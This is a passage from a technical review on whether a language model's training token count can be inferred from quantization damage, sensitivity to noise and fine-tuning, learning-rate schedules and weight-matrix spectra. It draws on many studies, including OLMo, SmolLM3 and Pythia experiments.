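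These three models are a fairly easy test because Meta trained them all and even the least trained had about 140 tokens per parameter. None is near the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of 20, so the comparison does not show how well the method would identify a model trained at that ratio.

### Other ways to disturb a model

If longer training makes a model more fragile to weight changes in general, not just to rounding, then random noise and fine-tuning should also do more damage to models trained on more tokens. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

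"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" tested OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout its training. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But when several checkpoints were fine-tuned to follow instructions using Anthropic-HH, a set of example conversations, the one from 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much training. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining.

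The checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than their token counts. Springer and colleagues therefore trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and in each one the learning rate fell all the way to zero by the end. They then added noise to the weights:

new weights = weights + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with covariance γ²Σ

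Here Σ describes the spread of the weights before training, and γ sets the strength of the noise and is unrelated to the γ in Kumar's law. With the same γ, perplexity on web text rose more in models that had trained for longer. With strong enough noise, more pretraining made the disturbed model worse overall. The same thing happened with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

Their mathematical analysis gives a reason for this in a very simple network, which multiplies two d × d matrices to imitate a target matrix. Such a network learns the target's singular values one at a time, starting with the largest. Learning the n-th singular value, σ_n, changes the loss after noise by at least

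(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n

Each newly learned value improves the original network but also adds a direction in which noise can harm it. Once the next value is smaller than 2dγ², the added harm exceeds the improvement, so further training raises the loss of the network with noise. This has not been proven for large language models, but it makes the link between long training and fragility more plausible than a curve fit alone would.

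Noise has some advantages over rounding as a signal, because its strength can be set to any value and the result does not depend on a grid or on the sample text that GPTQ needs. But Σ depends on how the developer initialized the weights, and released files don't contain those starting values. An evaluator would have to guess them from common practice or scale the noise to the trained weights, whose size changes during training. Nobody has published a formula that converts noise damage into D for models of a billion parameters or more, so this method would need reference models too.

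Damage from fine-tuning is a much weaker clue to the token count. In the same experiments, Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B after as many as 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter, so a model can have more than 20 times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters without showing the effect. When the effect does appear, it is a difference of a few percent between two checkpoints of the same model, and an evaluator normally has only the last one.

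The result also depends on the fine-tuning method. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four open 1-billion-parameter models at several learning rates. Among models that reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that switching gradually from pretraining text to instruction data weakened the overtraining effect in OLMo-1B, as did mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

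The underlying trend has some independent support. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make OLMo checkpoints less stable when fine-tuned on math problems, but that it made fine-tuning more stable in small vision models.

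## Does quantization damage show how long training was, or how it ended?

In most training runs the learning rate falls as the token count rises, so an experiment that compares short and long training usually compares different learning rates too. Ouyang and colleagues measured damage at several checkpoints of the Pythia models, and the rate was lower at each later checkpoint. Kumar and colleagues used a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls over almost the whole run, so their longer runs spent more steps at low rates. If the falling rate causes the damage, the damage from rounding a model would show how its training ended and perhaps very little about D.

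### Damage along real training runs

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping investigated this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They rounded hundreds of checkpoints from six open model projects (OLMo, OLMo 2, SmolLM3, Apertus, Open-sci and Amber) to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. The largest model had 32 billion parameters and the longest run covered 15 trillion tokens. They report damage as a fraction of the original loss:

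relative damage = (loss after rounding / loss before rounding) − 1

At a loss of 2 nats, a relative damage of 5% is 0.1 nats.

SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, is the clearest case because its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens, or about 3,300 per parameter, and only then let it decay. Quantization damage rose quickly at the start of training and stayed nearly flat through the rest of the constant phase. When the learning rate began to fall, damage jumped by far more than it had risen at any earlier point, while the held-out loss improved.

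The quick early rise still matters for telling a Chinchilla-optimal model from an overtrained one. For SmolLM3, 20 tokens per parameter is only 60 billion tokens, less than 1% of the run.

The Open-sci models, which have 1.3 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. In the OLMo 2 models, damage grew gradually during a long cosine learning-rate decay, then sharply during a short, steep linear one. Damage to Amber at 4 bits, however, rose steeply after a brief spike in its loss, for reasons Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify. Apertus had large, erratic damage from the beginning, possibly because of numerical faults. An evaluator with only the final weights could mistake either problem for a sign of long training.

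These runs are good evidence that learning-rate decay increases quantization damage. They can't show whether damage would have jumped less after a shorter run, because SmolLM3's developers decayed the learning rate only once, near the end of training.

### The same decay after different amounts of training

To separate the two causes, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate of 0.003 and decayed the rate to zero at several points. This produced finished models trained on about 10 to 100 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 600 tokens per parameter. Quantizing to 4 bits damaged all of them by a comparable amount, whereas Kumar's law predicts 3.2 times as much damage at 100 billion tokens as at 10 billion. The trends were similar with AWQ and LLM.int8(), another rounding method.

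The appendix gives the length of the decay as both 1,900 steps and 10% of the run, which would be 19,000 steps, so the actual length is unclear. If the decay had the same length in every run, the longer runs did not spend extra time at low learning rates, unlike longer runs with a cosine schedule.

They also repeated the design of Kumar and colleagues with models of 70 and 160 million parameters, training each to several token counts under two learning-rate schedules. With the cosine schedule, damage grew with the token count, as in the original. With a constant rate followed by a decay, damage stayed level in the 160-million-parameter model and grew slowly in the 70-million-parameter one. The constant-then-decay schedule could also reach a lower loss before rounding than the cosine schedule, so reducing the damage did not require a worse model.

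This result undermines the formula for D, which relies on Kumar's exponent of 0.507 on the token count. If the true exponent were 0.1, a 10% error in the damage would change the estimate by a factor of 2.6 instead of by 21%. If damage did not depend on D, as in the 160-million-parameter test, it could not be used to estimate D.

### Curvature

The likely link between learning rate and damage is the curvature, or sharpness, of the loss, which Kumar and colleagues had also suggested as a cause of fragility. If the rounding errors in the formula δ ≈ ½εᵀHε are independent and have variance σ², the average damage is

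δ ≈ ½ · σ² · tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the eigenvalues of H, so it measures the total curvature across all directions. Plain rounding to values spaced s apart gives errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, with a variance of s²/12, so the damage is about s² · tr(H)/24. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the spacing 15/7 times wider, which multiplies the damage by 4.6, fairly close to the factor of 5.4 in Kumar's law. In this approximation, the token count can affect the damage only by changing the curvature or the range of the weights.

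The learning rate limits how much curvature training can tolerate. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½λx², where λ is the curvature and x the distance from the minimum. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new x = x − η · λx = (1 − ηλ) · x

If the learning rate η times the curvature λ is above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than the last, so the weights cannot settle in a valley with curvature above 2/η. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold, which lets the weights move into narrower valleys. These have a lower loss but leave less room for rounding errors. Optimizers such as Adam scale the step separately for each weight, so the 2/η limit doesn't apply exactly to them.

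Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace throughout training for the 160-million-parameter model. It stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly at each decay, much as the quantization damage did. Early in the constant phase only the largest eigenvalue rose, but during decay all 25 of the largest rose. In runs with lower peak learning rates, rounding moved the weights less but raised the loss more, because the valley was narrower.

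They also ruled out the explanation that the model becomes fragile because the gradient of the loss grows near the end of training. Quantization did almost identical damage when the optimizer suppressed much of this growth.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found supporting evidence in larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they report that decay led to sharper minima than a constant learning rate. They mainly studied fine-tuning, where the models trained without decay did better, although decay may give the better base model.

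### Other choices that change the damage

The peak learning rate in a run affects quantization damage even when the rate later decays to zero. In the 160-million-parameter model, every increase in the peak rate reduced the damage. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar losses before rounding, but rounding did less damage to the model trained at 0.003, so an evaluator could not detect the difference from the loss before rounding. Higher peak rates also reduced the damage in OLMo 2 7B, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained for 250 billion tokens at four different rates and then for 50 billion more with a falling rate.

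Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same effect in a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens. Damage was lowest at the highest learning rate they tried, ten times the rate that gave the best base model. Decaying the learning rate over the last 10% of the run also did less harm than decaying it over the last 20%.

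Many optimizers apply weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, with a strength the developer chooses. Among models with about the same loss, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization did less damage when weight decay was stronger, though the effect was smaller than that of the learning rate.

**Averaging checkpoints.** Instead of decaying the rate, a developer can keep it constant and average the last few checkpoints:

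averaged weights = w₀θ₀ + w₁θ₁ + … + w₍M−1₎θ₍M−1₎

Here θ₀ is the newest checkpoint, θ₁ the one before it, and so on, and the M coefficients w sum to 1. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged five checkpoints of a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate. Before rounding, the averaged model had a higher loss than models trained with learning-rate decay, but after rounding to 3 bits it had a lower loss than all of them.

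*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a trade-off. Averaging cancels random fluctuations between checkpoints, which makes the model more robust, but it also mixes in older weights that have learned less. The sum of the squared coefficients is the share of random variance that remains, and the weighted average age of the checkpoints measures the lag from older weights. For ten checkpoints, equal coefficients leave 10% of the variance at an average age of 4.5 checkpoints, while coefficients that fall linearly with age leave 12.7% at an average age of 3.

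In the experiments, reducing noise mattered more than reducing lag when rounding was coarse, and less when it was fine, so equal averaging coefficients did better at 2 bits and falling ones did better at 4 bits. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaging gave a lower mean perplexity after rounding than either of two decay schedules, and the gain was largest at 2 bits.

Some developers already use averaging, as the K2 Team did for most of its K2-Horizon models, so those models may be less fragile than their token counts suggest.

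**Sharpness-aware training** moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards flatter regions. Watts and colleagues found that it cut 4-bit damage by a factor of two to three in the 60-million-parameter models with the most training. By Kumar's law, that would lower an estimate of D by a factor of about four to nine. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, the estimate would fall to between about 220 and 480, not far above the dividing line of 194.

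The sharpness-aware method can reduce quantization damage even when used for only about the last 1% of training. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens and trained two copies for another 50 billion tokens, one of them with the sharpness-aware method. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the ordinary copy's average score on ten benchmarks by 4.3 points and the other copy's by 2.3. About 80% of the gap between the two rounded copies came from a single test of school mathematics, so the benefit may be less general than the average suggests.

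Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also rounded SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each training stage that followed pretraining. Training on longer documents reduced the damage from rounding, while mid-training, which added general reasoning skills, greatly increased it. Fine-tuning on examples reduced it again, as did the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The released model is a weighted average of the final checkpoint (90%) and one from mid-training (10%), and rounding damaged it less than either.

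Quantization damage thus rose and fell several times while the token count kept growing. An evaluator who has only the assistant version of a model can't assume that the base model is damaged equally, or even know which of the two is damaged more.

**Low-precision training.** Kumar and colleagues describe the robustness of models trained with low-precision weights by multiplying the damage by

1 − e^(−C · (training bits − test bits))

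where C is a fitted constant. The damage is zero when the two precisions are equal. With C set to 1, which they use as an illustration, a model trained with 5-bit weights and rounded to 4 bits has 63% of the usual damage, and one trained with 8-bit weights has 98%. The effect is therefore large only when the training precision is close to the test precision. Training at low precision also acts like a reduction in the parameter count, which raises damage, but the gain in robustness was larger in their runs.

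Testing at several bit widths could expose this kind of training. A model trained with 4-bit weights would have almost no damage at 4 bits and a lot at 3, whereas the damage at 3 bits is usually 5.4 times the damage at 4.

### Does the token count matter at all?

The experiments that vary the token count disagree, but they also differ in what they held fixed.

| Runs | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Schedule | Peak rate | Damage as tokens increase |
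|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 30–220 million | 7–870 | cosine | same for every run of a given size | rises 3.2-fold per tenfold increase |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | 160 million | 60–600 | constant, then decay | same for every run | about level |
| Watts and colleagues | 60 million | 200–3,200 | cosine, and constant then decay | lower for longer runs | rises strongly |

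Kumar and colleagues tried linear decay in their 30-million-parameter model and found the same growth in damage. A linear schedule, like a cosine one, lowers the learning rate from soon after the start until the end. The test therefore shows that the exact shape of the decay curve is unimportant, but it provides little evidence about a run that keeps the rate constant for most of its length.

The runs from Watts and colleagues can't separate the effect of token count from that of peak learning rate. Damage grew strongly with token count even when they kept the rate constant until the last 10% of the run and then decayed it, which seems to favor token count as the cause. But they also lowered the peak rate as the runs got longer, from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion, and a lower peak rate raises damage by itself. They chose these rates to give the lowest loss, and for each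 longer run they tried only lower rates than before.

The best evidence against a direct effect of the token count is that damage stayed level in the 160-million-parameter model, but this result comes from one model size and one peak learning rate, 15 times higher than SmolLM3's. Damage grew slowly in the 70-million-parameter model, which suggests that some effect remains, perhaps because a smaller model reaches a higher ratio of tokens to parameters with the same amount of text.

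The controlled runs also don't include the most important comparison. The 160-million-parameter model would be Chinchilla-optimal at 3.2 billion tokens, about a third of the shortest run. The runs of Watts and colleagues start at 100 tokens per parameter or more. Kumar's runs cover 20 tokens per parameter, but only with a learning rate that falls throughout training. Settling the question would require training models at one fixed peak learning rate, decaying the rate at points from 20 to several thousand tokens per parameter, and quantizing each model.

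### What remains when the schedule is unknown

Low quantization damage is weak evidence of short training. A Chinchilla-optimal model might show little damage, but so might a heavily overtrained one whose developer averaged checkpoints, used a high peak learning rate or trained with quantized weights. Developers have good reason to make these choices, because most users run small models in quantized form.

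High damage is somewhat better evidence of long training. Damage grew with the token count in some of the experiments, and in SmolLM3 it rose quickly early in training. The learning rate that gives the lowest loss also tends to be lower for longer runs, so a developer who tunes for loss will usually end up with a more fragile model after long training. An evaluator can use this correlation without knowing whether the token count or the learning rate causes the damage. The correlation fails for a lightly trained model whose developer chose an unusually low peak rate or added a mid-training stage like SmolLM3's.

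Neither case supports a numerical estimate of D. To judge how much weight to give the signal, an evaluator can quantize SmolLM3 checkpoints from just before and just after its learning-rate decay. Their token counts differ by only about a tenth, so nearly all of the change in damage comes from the schedule. If the damage to the unknown model differs from the damage to its reference models by less than that change, the difference may come entirely from how its training ended.

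## What does the weight spectrum record about the length of training?

An evaluator can compute the weight spectrum from the released files alone, whereas loss and quantization damage also depend on the text chosen for the test. The spectrum could help to estimate D if some feature of it changed steadily during training and depended little on the rest of the training recipe.

### Singular values

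Each layer of a language model multiplies vectors by weight matrices, and a matrix stretches some vectors more than others. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. The numbers 3 and 1 are its singular values. Any matrix W splits in the same way into perpendicular input directions, each with its own stretching factor and output direction:

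W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns has 1,024 singular values, so researchers usually condense them into a few statistics.

The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is 3 in the example. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, here √10 or about 3.16. Two further statistics estimate how many directions the matrix really uses:

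stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The example has a stable rank of 1.1 and an effective rank of 1.75. The two can differ far more on large matrices. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and a thousand of 1 also has a stable rank of 1.1, but its effective rank is 724. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer the effective rank because it predicts how far a model can be compressed. Cutting each matrix down to that many directions preserved their models' quality, and cutting further sharply reduced it.

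### What a random matrix looks like

Before training, developers fill the weight matrices with random numbers, and random matrices have a known spectrum. Let W have m rows and n columns, with m at least as large as n, and independent entries of variance v. The eigenvalues of WᵀW/m, which equal σ²/m, then follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution:

ρ(λ) = m/(2πnv) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

λ₊ = v(1 + √(n/m))² and λ₋ = v(1 − √(n/m))²

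Apart from small fluctuations, all eigenvalues fall within these two limits. For the 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, the limits are 0.25v and 2.25v, so the largest singular value is only three times the smallest. An eigenvalue far above the upper limit is a sign that training has put structure into the matrix.

The spectra of many trained matrices instead have a long tail of large eigenvalues that roughly follows a power law:

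ρ(λ) = c · λ^(−α), for λ above some starting value

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Under a pure power law, the share of tail eigenvalues more than ten times the starting value is 10^(1−α), which is 10% for α = 2 and 0.1% for α = 4. With k eigenvalues in the tail, the usual estimate is

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ_start)

and its standard error is about (α − 1)/√k. A tail of 30 eigenvalues with α = 3 therefore gives an error of almost 0.4. To check whether a power law fits at all, researchers compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the actual cumulative distribution and the fitted one.

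### WeightWatcher and its scale

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) proposed that these shapes reveal how well a network has trained. It describes a trained matrix as random noise plus signal and sorts spectra into "5+1" phases. At first the spectrum looks random. Then a little signal appears just past the upper limit, separate spikes form beyond it, and the random bulk begins to decay until the whole spectrum is heavy-tailed. The extra phase is a failure called rank collapse, in which a few huge eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the matrix loses nearly all its information.

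They found heavy tails in nearly every large image-recognition network they examined, while LeNet5, a small early network, had a random bulk with a few spikes. A network's phase does not by itself show how long it was trained, because a developer can move it through the phases without changing the intended length of training. In their experiment on a miniature version of the image network AlexNet, reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 moved the spectra of the fully connected layers smoothly from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy rose along the way.

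Martin's software, WeightWatcher, fits α to each layer of a model. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026), a layer is usually considered well trained if α is between 2 and 4, undertrained or close to random if α is above 4, and probably overfitted if α is below 2. Slides from Martin's company, Calculation Consulting, extend the well-trained range to 6, as does the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), whose developers ran the tool on their own language model. *SETOL* (2025), a later version of the theory, treats α = 2 as ideal and lower values as a possible sign of slight overfitting.

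On this scale, "undertrained" and "overtrained" don't refer to the ratio of tokens to parameters. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, a model of the same size that generates text by gradually filling in blanks. The paper labels LLaDA's early layers overtrained because their α is strikingly low compared with that of the other layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, α is much more even across the layers, although its family supplies the standard example of a model heavily overtrained in the tokens-per-parameter sense.

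### Why heavy tails go with good models

Heavy tails do seem to accompany quality, and Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, offer a statistical reason. They use the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the training data given the features that the network has learned. A lower free energy should mean better features. For a network that fits its training data exactly, they show that one can compute the free energy from the weights of the final layer alone, apart from terms that cancel between models trained on the same data. With the best regularization strength it comes to

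F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G)

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. The small matrix above has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so A = 5, G = 3 and the last term is 0.26.

Wilson and colleagues calculated the free energy for a family of heavy-tailed spectra in which two parameters, κ and β, set the heaviness. The free energy is lowest at a particular ratio of κ to β, so a tail can be too heavy as well as too light. At that ratio, the free energy falls as κ rises. Large language models reached the ratio early in training, and after that their performance improved as κ rose.

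The derivation does not quite apply to language models, which never fit their training text exactly. The empirical evidence for using the metric on them is that it tracked test accuracy among the Pythia models and among Qwen3.5 models. But even a perfect measure of quality would be a poor measure of D. The finished Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. The larger models are better, so a metric that ranks them by quality puts the least overtrained model first.

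Quality, like loss, also depends on the training recipe and the text, so estimating quality from the spectrum would only add another source of error when inverting a scaling law.

### One size of model at four token counts

A more direct test is to train models of one size on different amounts of text and compare their spectra. *Diffract* comes closest to this. In it, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained three 1-billion-parameter models on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens of web text, using the architecture and settings of OLMo 2. Each run had its own complete cosine schedule, so all three are finished models rather than mid-run checkpoints. For a fourth token count, 4 trillion, they used the OLMo team's released checkpoint.

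The range, from about 20 to about 4,000 tokens per parameter, suits the question well. The table shows the results. Its last column is calculated from the published settings, as explained below.

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Spectral and Frobenius norms | Spectra of attention heads | Starting weights left after weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 20 | below the peak | power-law tail starts to form | 81% |
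| 100 billion | 100 | highest | outliers and several narrow peaks appear | 35% |
| 400 billion | 400 | below the peak | more complex | 1.5% |
| 4 trillion | 4,000 | below the peak | complex, with outliers and peaks | practically none |

The norms are a poor measure of D because they rise and then fall. A norm slightly below the peak could belong to a model trained on 50 billion tokens or to one trained on several hundred billion. *Diffract* and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) both found this pattern. The latter followed one feed-forward matrix through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some of the matrix's singular values grew much more than others, then contracted as training continued.

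Weight decay is a likely cause of the fall. In the runs by Borodin and colleagues, the optimizer multiplied every weight by (1 − 0.1 × learning rate) at each step. The learning rate peaked at 0.0004 and fell to a tenth of that, and each step covered about 2.1 million tokens. Over the 20-billion-token run, this would shrink the random starting values to 81% of their original size, so most of the starting noise remains in the matrix, along with whatever training has added. By 400 billion tokens, hardly any of the starting values are left, and the size of the weights depends on the balance between new updates and decay. If this explanation is right, the position of the peak depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps, and a developer who doubled the weight decay would reach it with roughly half as many tokens.

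The power-law tail can't distinguish short training from long training either, because it is already present at 20 tokens per parameter. An evaluator who found a heavy tail could conclude only that the model had trained on at least that many tokens per parameter. Borodin and colleagues call the tail a necessary but not sufficient condition for better performance. The power-law fit, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, got worse as the token count rose.

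The most promising change is in the attention matrices, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. Borodin and colleagues split them into heads, which compute separate attention patterns in parallel, and examined each head's spectrum. At 20 billion tokens, the spectra had the simple heavy-tailed shape that Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts. From 100 billion on, they had isolated outliers and several narrow peaks, and neither the Marchenko–Pastur distribution nor a power law described them. Many layers with an effective rank far below the typical value also appeared at about this point. The feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately, stayed close to the simple shape throughout.

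The same complexity appeared in OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters after training on 4 to 6 trillion tokens, so the pattern isn't limited to small models. There were no short runs of these larger models for comparison, so these results don't establish how the pattern depends on D at those sizes.

The test has other limitations. The 4-trillion-token model comes from another team's run, so its training text and other details may differ from those of the three shorter runs. The 400-billion-token run reused a sample of 100 billion tokens, so the model was trained on the same text about four times. There is only one run at each token count, so the variation between runs is unknown. Borodin and colleagues also warn that their results cover only the OLMo family and one optimizer, AdamW.

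Finally, complexity so far describes how a plot looks. A head in the 1-billion-parameter model has only 128 singular values, too few to count peaks reliably without an agreed definition of a peak.

### A shape that settles early

If the overall shape of the spectrum stopped changing soon after training began, it could not show how long training lasted. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, report something close to this. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and Llama-style models with 0.5 and 2 billion, and divided each spectrum by its sum to remove the overall scale:

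normalized spectrum = Σ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

In GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), the normalized spectrum changed quickly for about 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to about 4. After that, its change per step dropped about a hundredfold and stayed low. The weights kept moving towards their final values for much longer, changing which inputs the layers stretched but hardly changing the stretching factors.

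The spectrum settles very early. Even at a million tokens per step, 1,000 steps would be 1 billion tokens, or 8 per parameter, which is less than half the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. A Chinchilla-optimal model and an overtrained one would therefore both have settled spectra.

However, their measure of similarity could miss large differences between spectra. It is the cosine between two lists of singular values, which is often close to 1 because the values are all positive and sorted in the same order. For example, a flat spectrum and one that declines evenly from 1.5 to 0.5 have a cosine of 0.96. The measure also covers whole projection matrices, which may blur the peaks that Borodin and colleagues saw in single heads. So the two studies are compatible, because the broad outline of the spectrum can settle within a few tokens per parameter while finer structure continues to develop in the attention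 heads.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why the change slows. In a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head, they prove that the normalized spectrum eventually changes by no more than an amount proportional to

learning rate / size of the weights

As the weights grow, an update of the same size makes less difference to their relative proportions. The proof assumes that the weights grow at every step, but Borodin and colleagues found a decline in norms, so the proof may not apply to long runs with weight decay. The experiments do support the role of the learning rate. When Zhang and colleagues cut the rate tenfold partway through training GPT-2 Small, the spectrum immediately began to change much less per step and the loss started to improve again.

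Released weights don't show how fast the spectrum was changing in any case, because they contain only its final state.

The distribution of individual weights is just as stable. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) fitted a curve to the middle 80% of the weight magnitudes in each matrix of 12 base models. The curve's shape parameter, k, is about 1.20 for normally distributed random weights. The models had trained on 300 billion to 36 trillion tokens, which ranged from about 43 tokens per parameter for Pythia-6.9B to about 4,500 for Qwen3-8B. The median k of their feed-forward matrices nevertheless stayed between 1.186 and 1.204.

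The result rules out a simple signal in the feed-forward weights, and it holds across seven model families instead of one. It concerns individual weights, not singular values, so the spectrum could still contain a signal. The query and key matrices, which determine the attention pattern, departed further from 1.20. These departures varied with the model's architecture, but Ding did not control for the training recipe.

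Differences between layers add another complication. In *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 130-million-parameter model for 25,000 steps and saw some matrices begin to concentrate on a few directions very early. The concentration became clearer as training continued, so it may carry some information about D. But it was strong in the query and key matrices, weak in several feed-forward matrices, and weaker in the middle layers than in the first and last.

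Llama 2 7B shows the same contrast. When Jaiswal and colleagues applied a single threshold that removed half of all the model's singular values, most query matrices lost more than 90% of theirs, while many feed-forward matrices kept most. An average over the whole model therefore depends on how the developer divided the parameters among layer types, so an evaluator has to compare layers of the same type.

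### Recipes that reshape the spectrum

Ordinary weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, so on its own it lowers the norms but does not change the normalized spectrum or the effective rank. For example, reducing singular values of 3 and 1 by 10% gives 2.7 and 0.9, and the effective rank is still 1.75.

Andriianov and colleagues designed a different rule, spectral weight decay, which subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value, so small values lose proportionally more. For example, subtracting 0.5 from singular values of 3 and 1 leaves 2.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank drops to 1.57. They applied the rule throughout the pretraining of a 257-million-parameter model. At one setting, the mean effective rank at the end was 2.17 times lower than without the rule, and the held-out loss was 1.10% higher.

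On a loss of 2 nats, that is 0.022 nats, enough to change a loss-based estimate of D by a factor of about 1.4 for the Chinchilla-optimal 8-billion-parameter model. The effective rank, by contrast, more than halved with no change in D, so any estimate that treated a low effective rank as a sign of long training would be badly wrong for such a model. Andriianov and colleagues proposed the rule only recently, so few released models can have used it, but its effect shows that the spectrum depends only loosely on the length of training.

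Conventional training recipes also affect the spectrum. Zhang and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model with and without ordinary weight decay. With weight decay, the normalized spectrum kept changing more at each step, probably because the weights stayed smaller, and the final loss was lower. In GPT-2 Small, the Muon optimizer, a newer alternative to AdamW, reduced the spectrum's change per step about tenfold while the loss fell faster. A developer can also aim for a particular tail. *AlphaDecay* (2025) describes a method that sets weight decay separately for each module to balance how heavy their tails are, and reports better pretraining results for models with up to 1 billion parameters.

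Comparing against reference models with the same optimizer and similar weight decay would partly correct for such effects, but developers who don't state D often leave out those settings too.

### Fine-tuning hardly changes it

The spectrum has a clear advantage over the loss and quantization damage because it survives fine-tuning. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples. It covered 12 chains of models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At every step of every chain, the cosine between the singular values before and after was above 0.9999. Two lists with a cosine that high typically differ by no more than about 1.4%, after correcting for an overall change of scale.

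Qi and colleagues also tested whether the small changes in singular values mattered. They split each weight update into one part that rescales existing singular values and another that changes the directions, then removed the rescaling part. In 24 of the 25 post-training steps that had clearly improved a model's average score on mathematics tests, this lowered the score by at most 4.3 points. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 400 times its size. Without the rescaling, it lost 20.3 points and often got stuck repeatedly reconsidering its reasoning.

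So an evaluator who has only the assistant version of a model can still learn the shape of the base model's spectrum. The norms are less reliable, because cosine similarity ignores scale and larger updates in these chains often rescaled all the singular values by a similar factor. The result also casts doubt on whether WeightWatcher can reveal much about individual stages of post-training, although the Bielik team used it on checkpoints from preference training to look for overtrained and undertrained layers.

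The same stability is a weakness when D should include the extra training. Borodin and colleagues trained their models further on 10 to 50 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions or ordinary text, a stage much like mid-training. The singular values barely changed. When they replaced a further-trained model's singular values with those from before the extra stage and kept its new directions, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, stayed the same. The learning rate in the extra stage started at the low value where pretraining had ended and fell to zero. If the spectra were equally stable in the model pretrained on 20 billion tokens, its token count could double without visibly changing its singular values.

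### What is left to measure

The attention heads are the best remaining place to look. An evaluator could compute three numbers for each head: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the best power-law fit, the number of singular values beyond the random limit, and the effective rank relative to the typical value for the same kind of matrix. In the OLMo-style models, a poor power-law fit and many low-rank outliers are associated with more than about 100 tokens per parameter, close to the dividing line of 83 in the 8-billion-parameter example.

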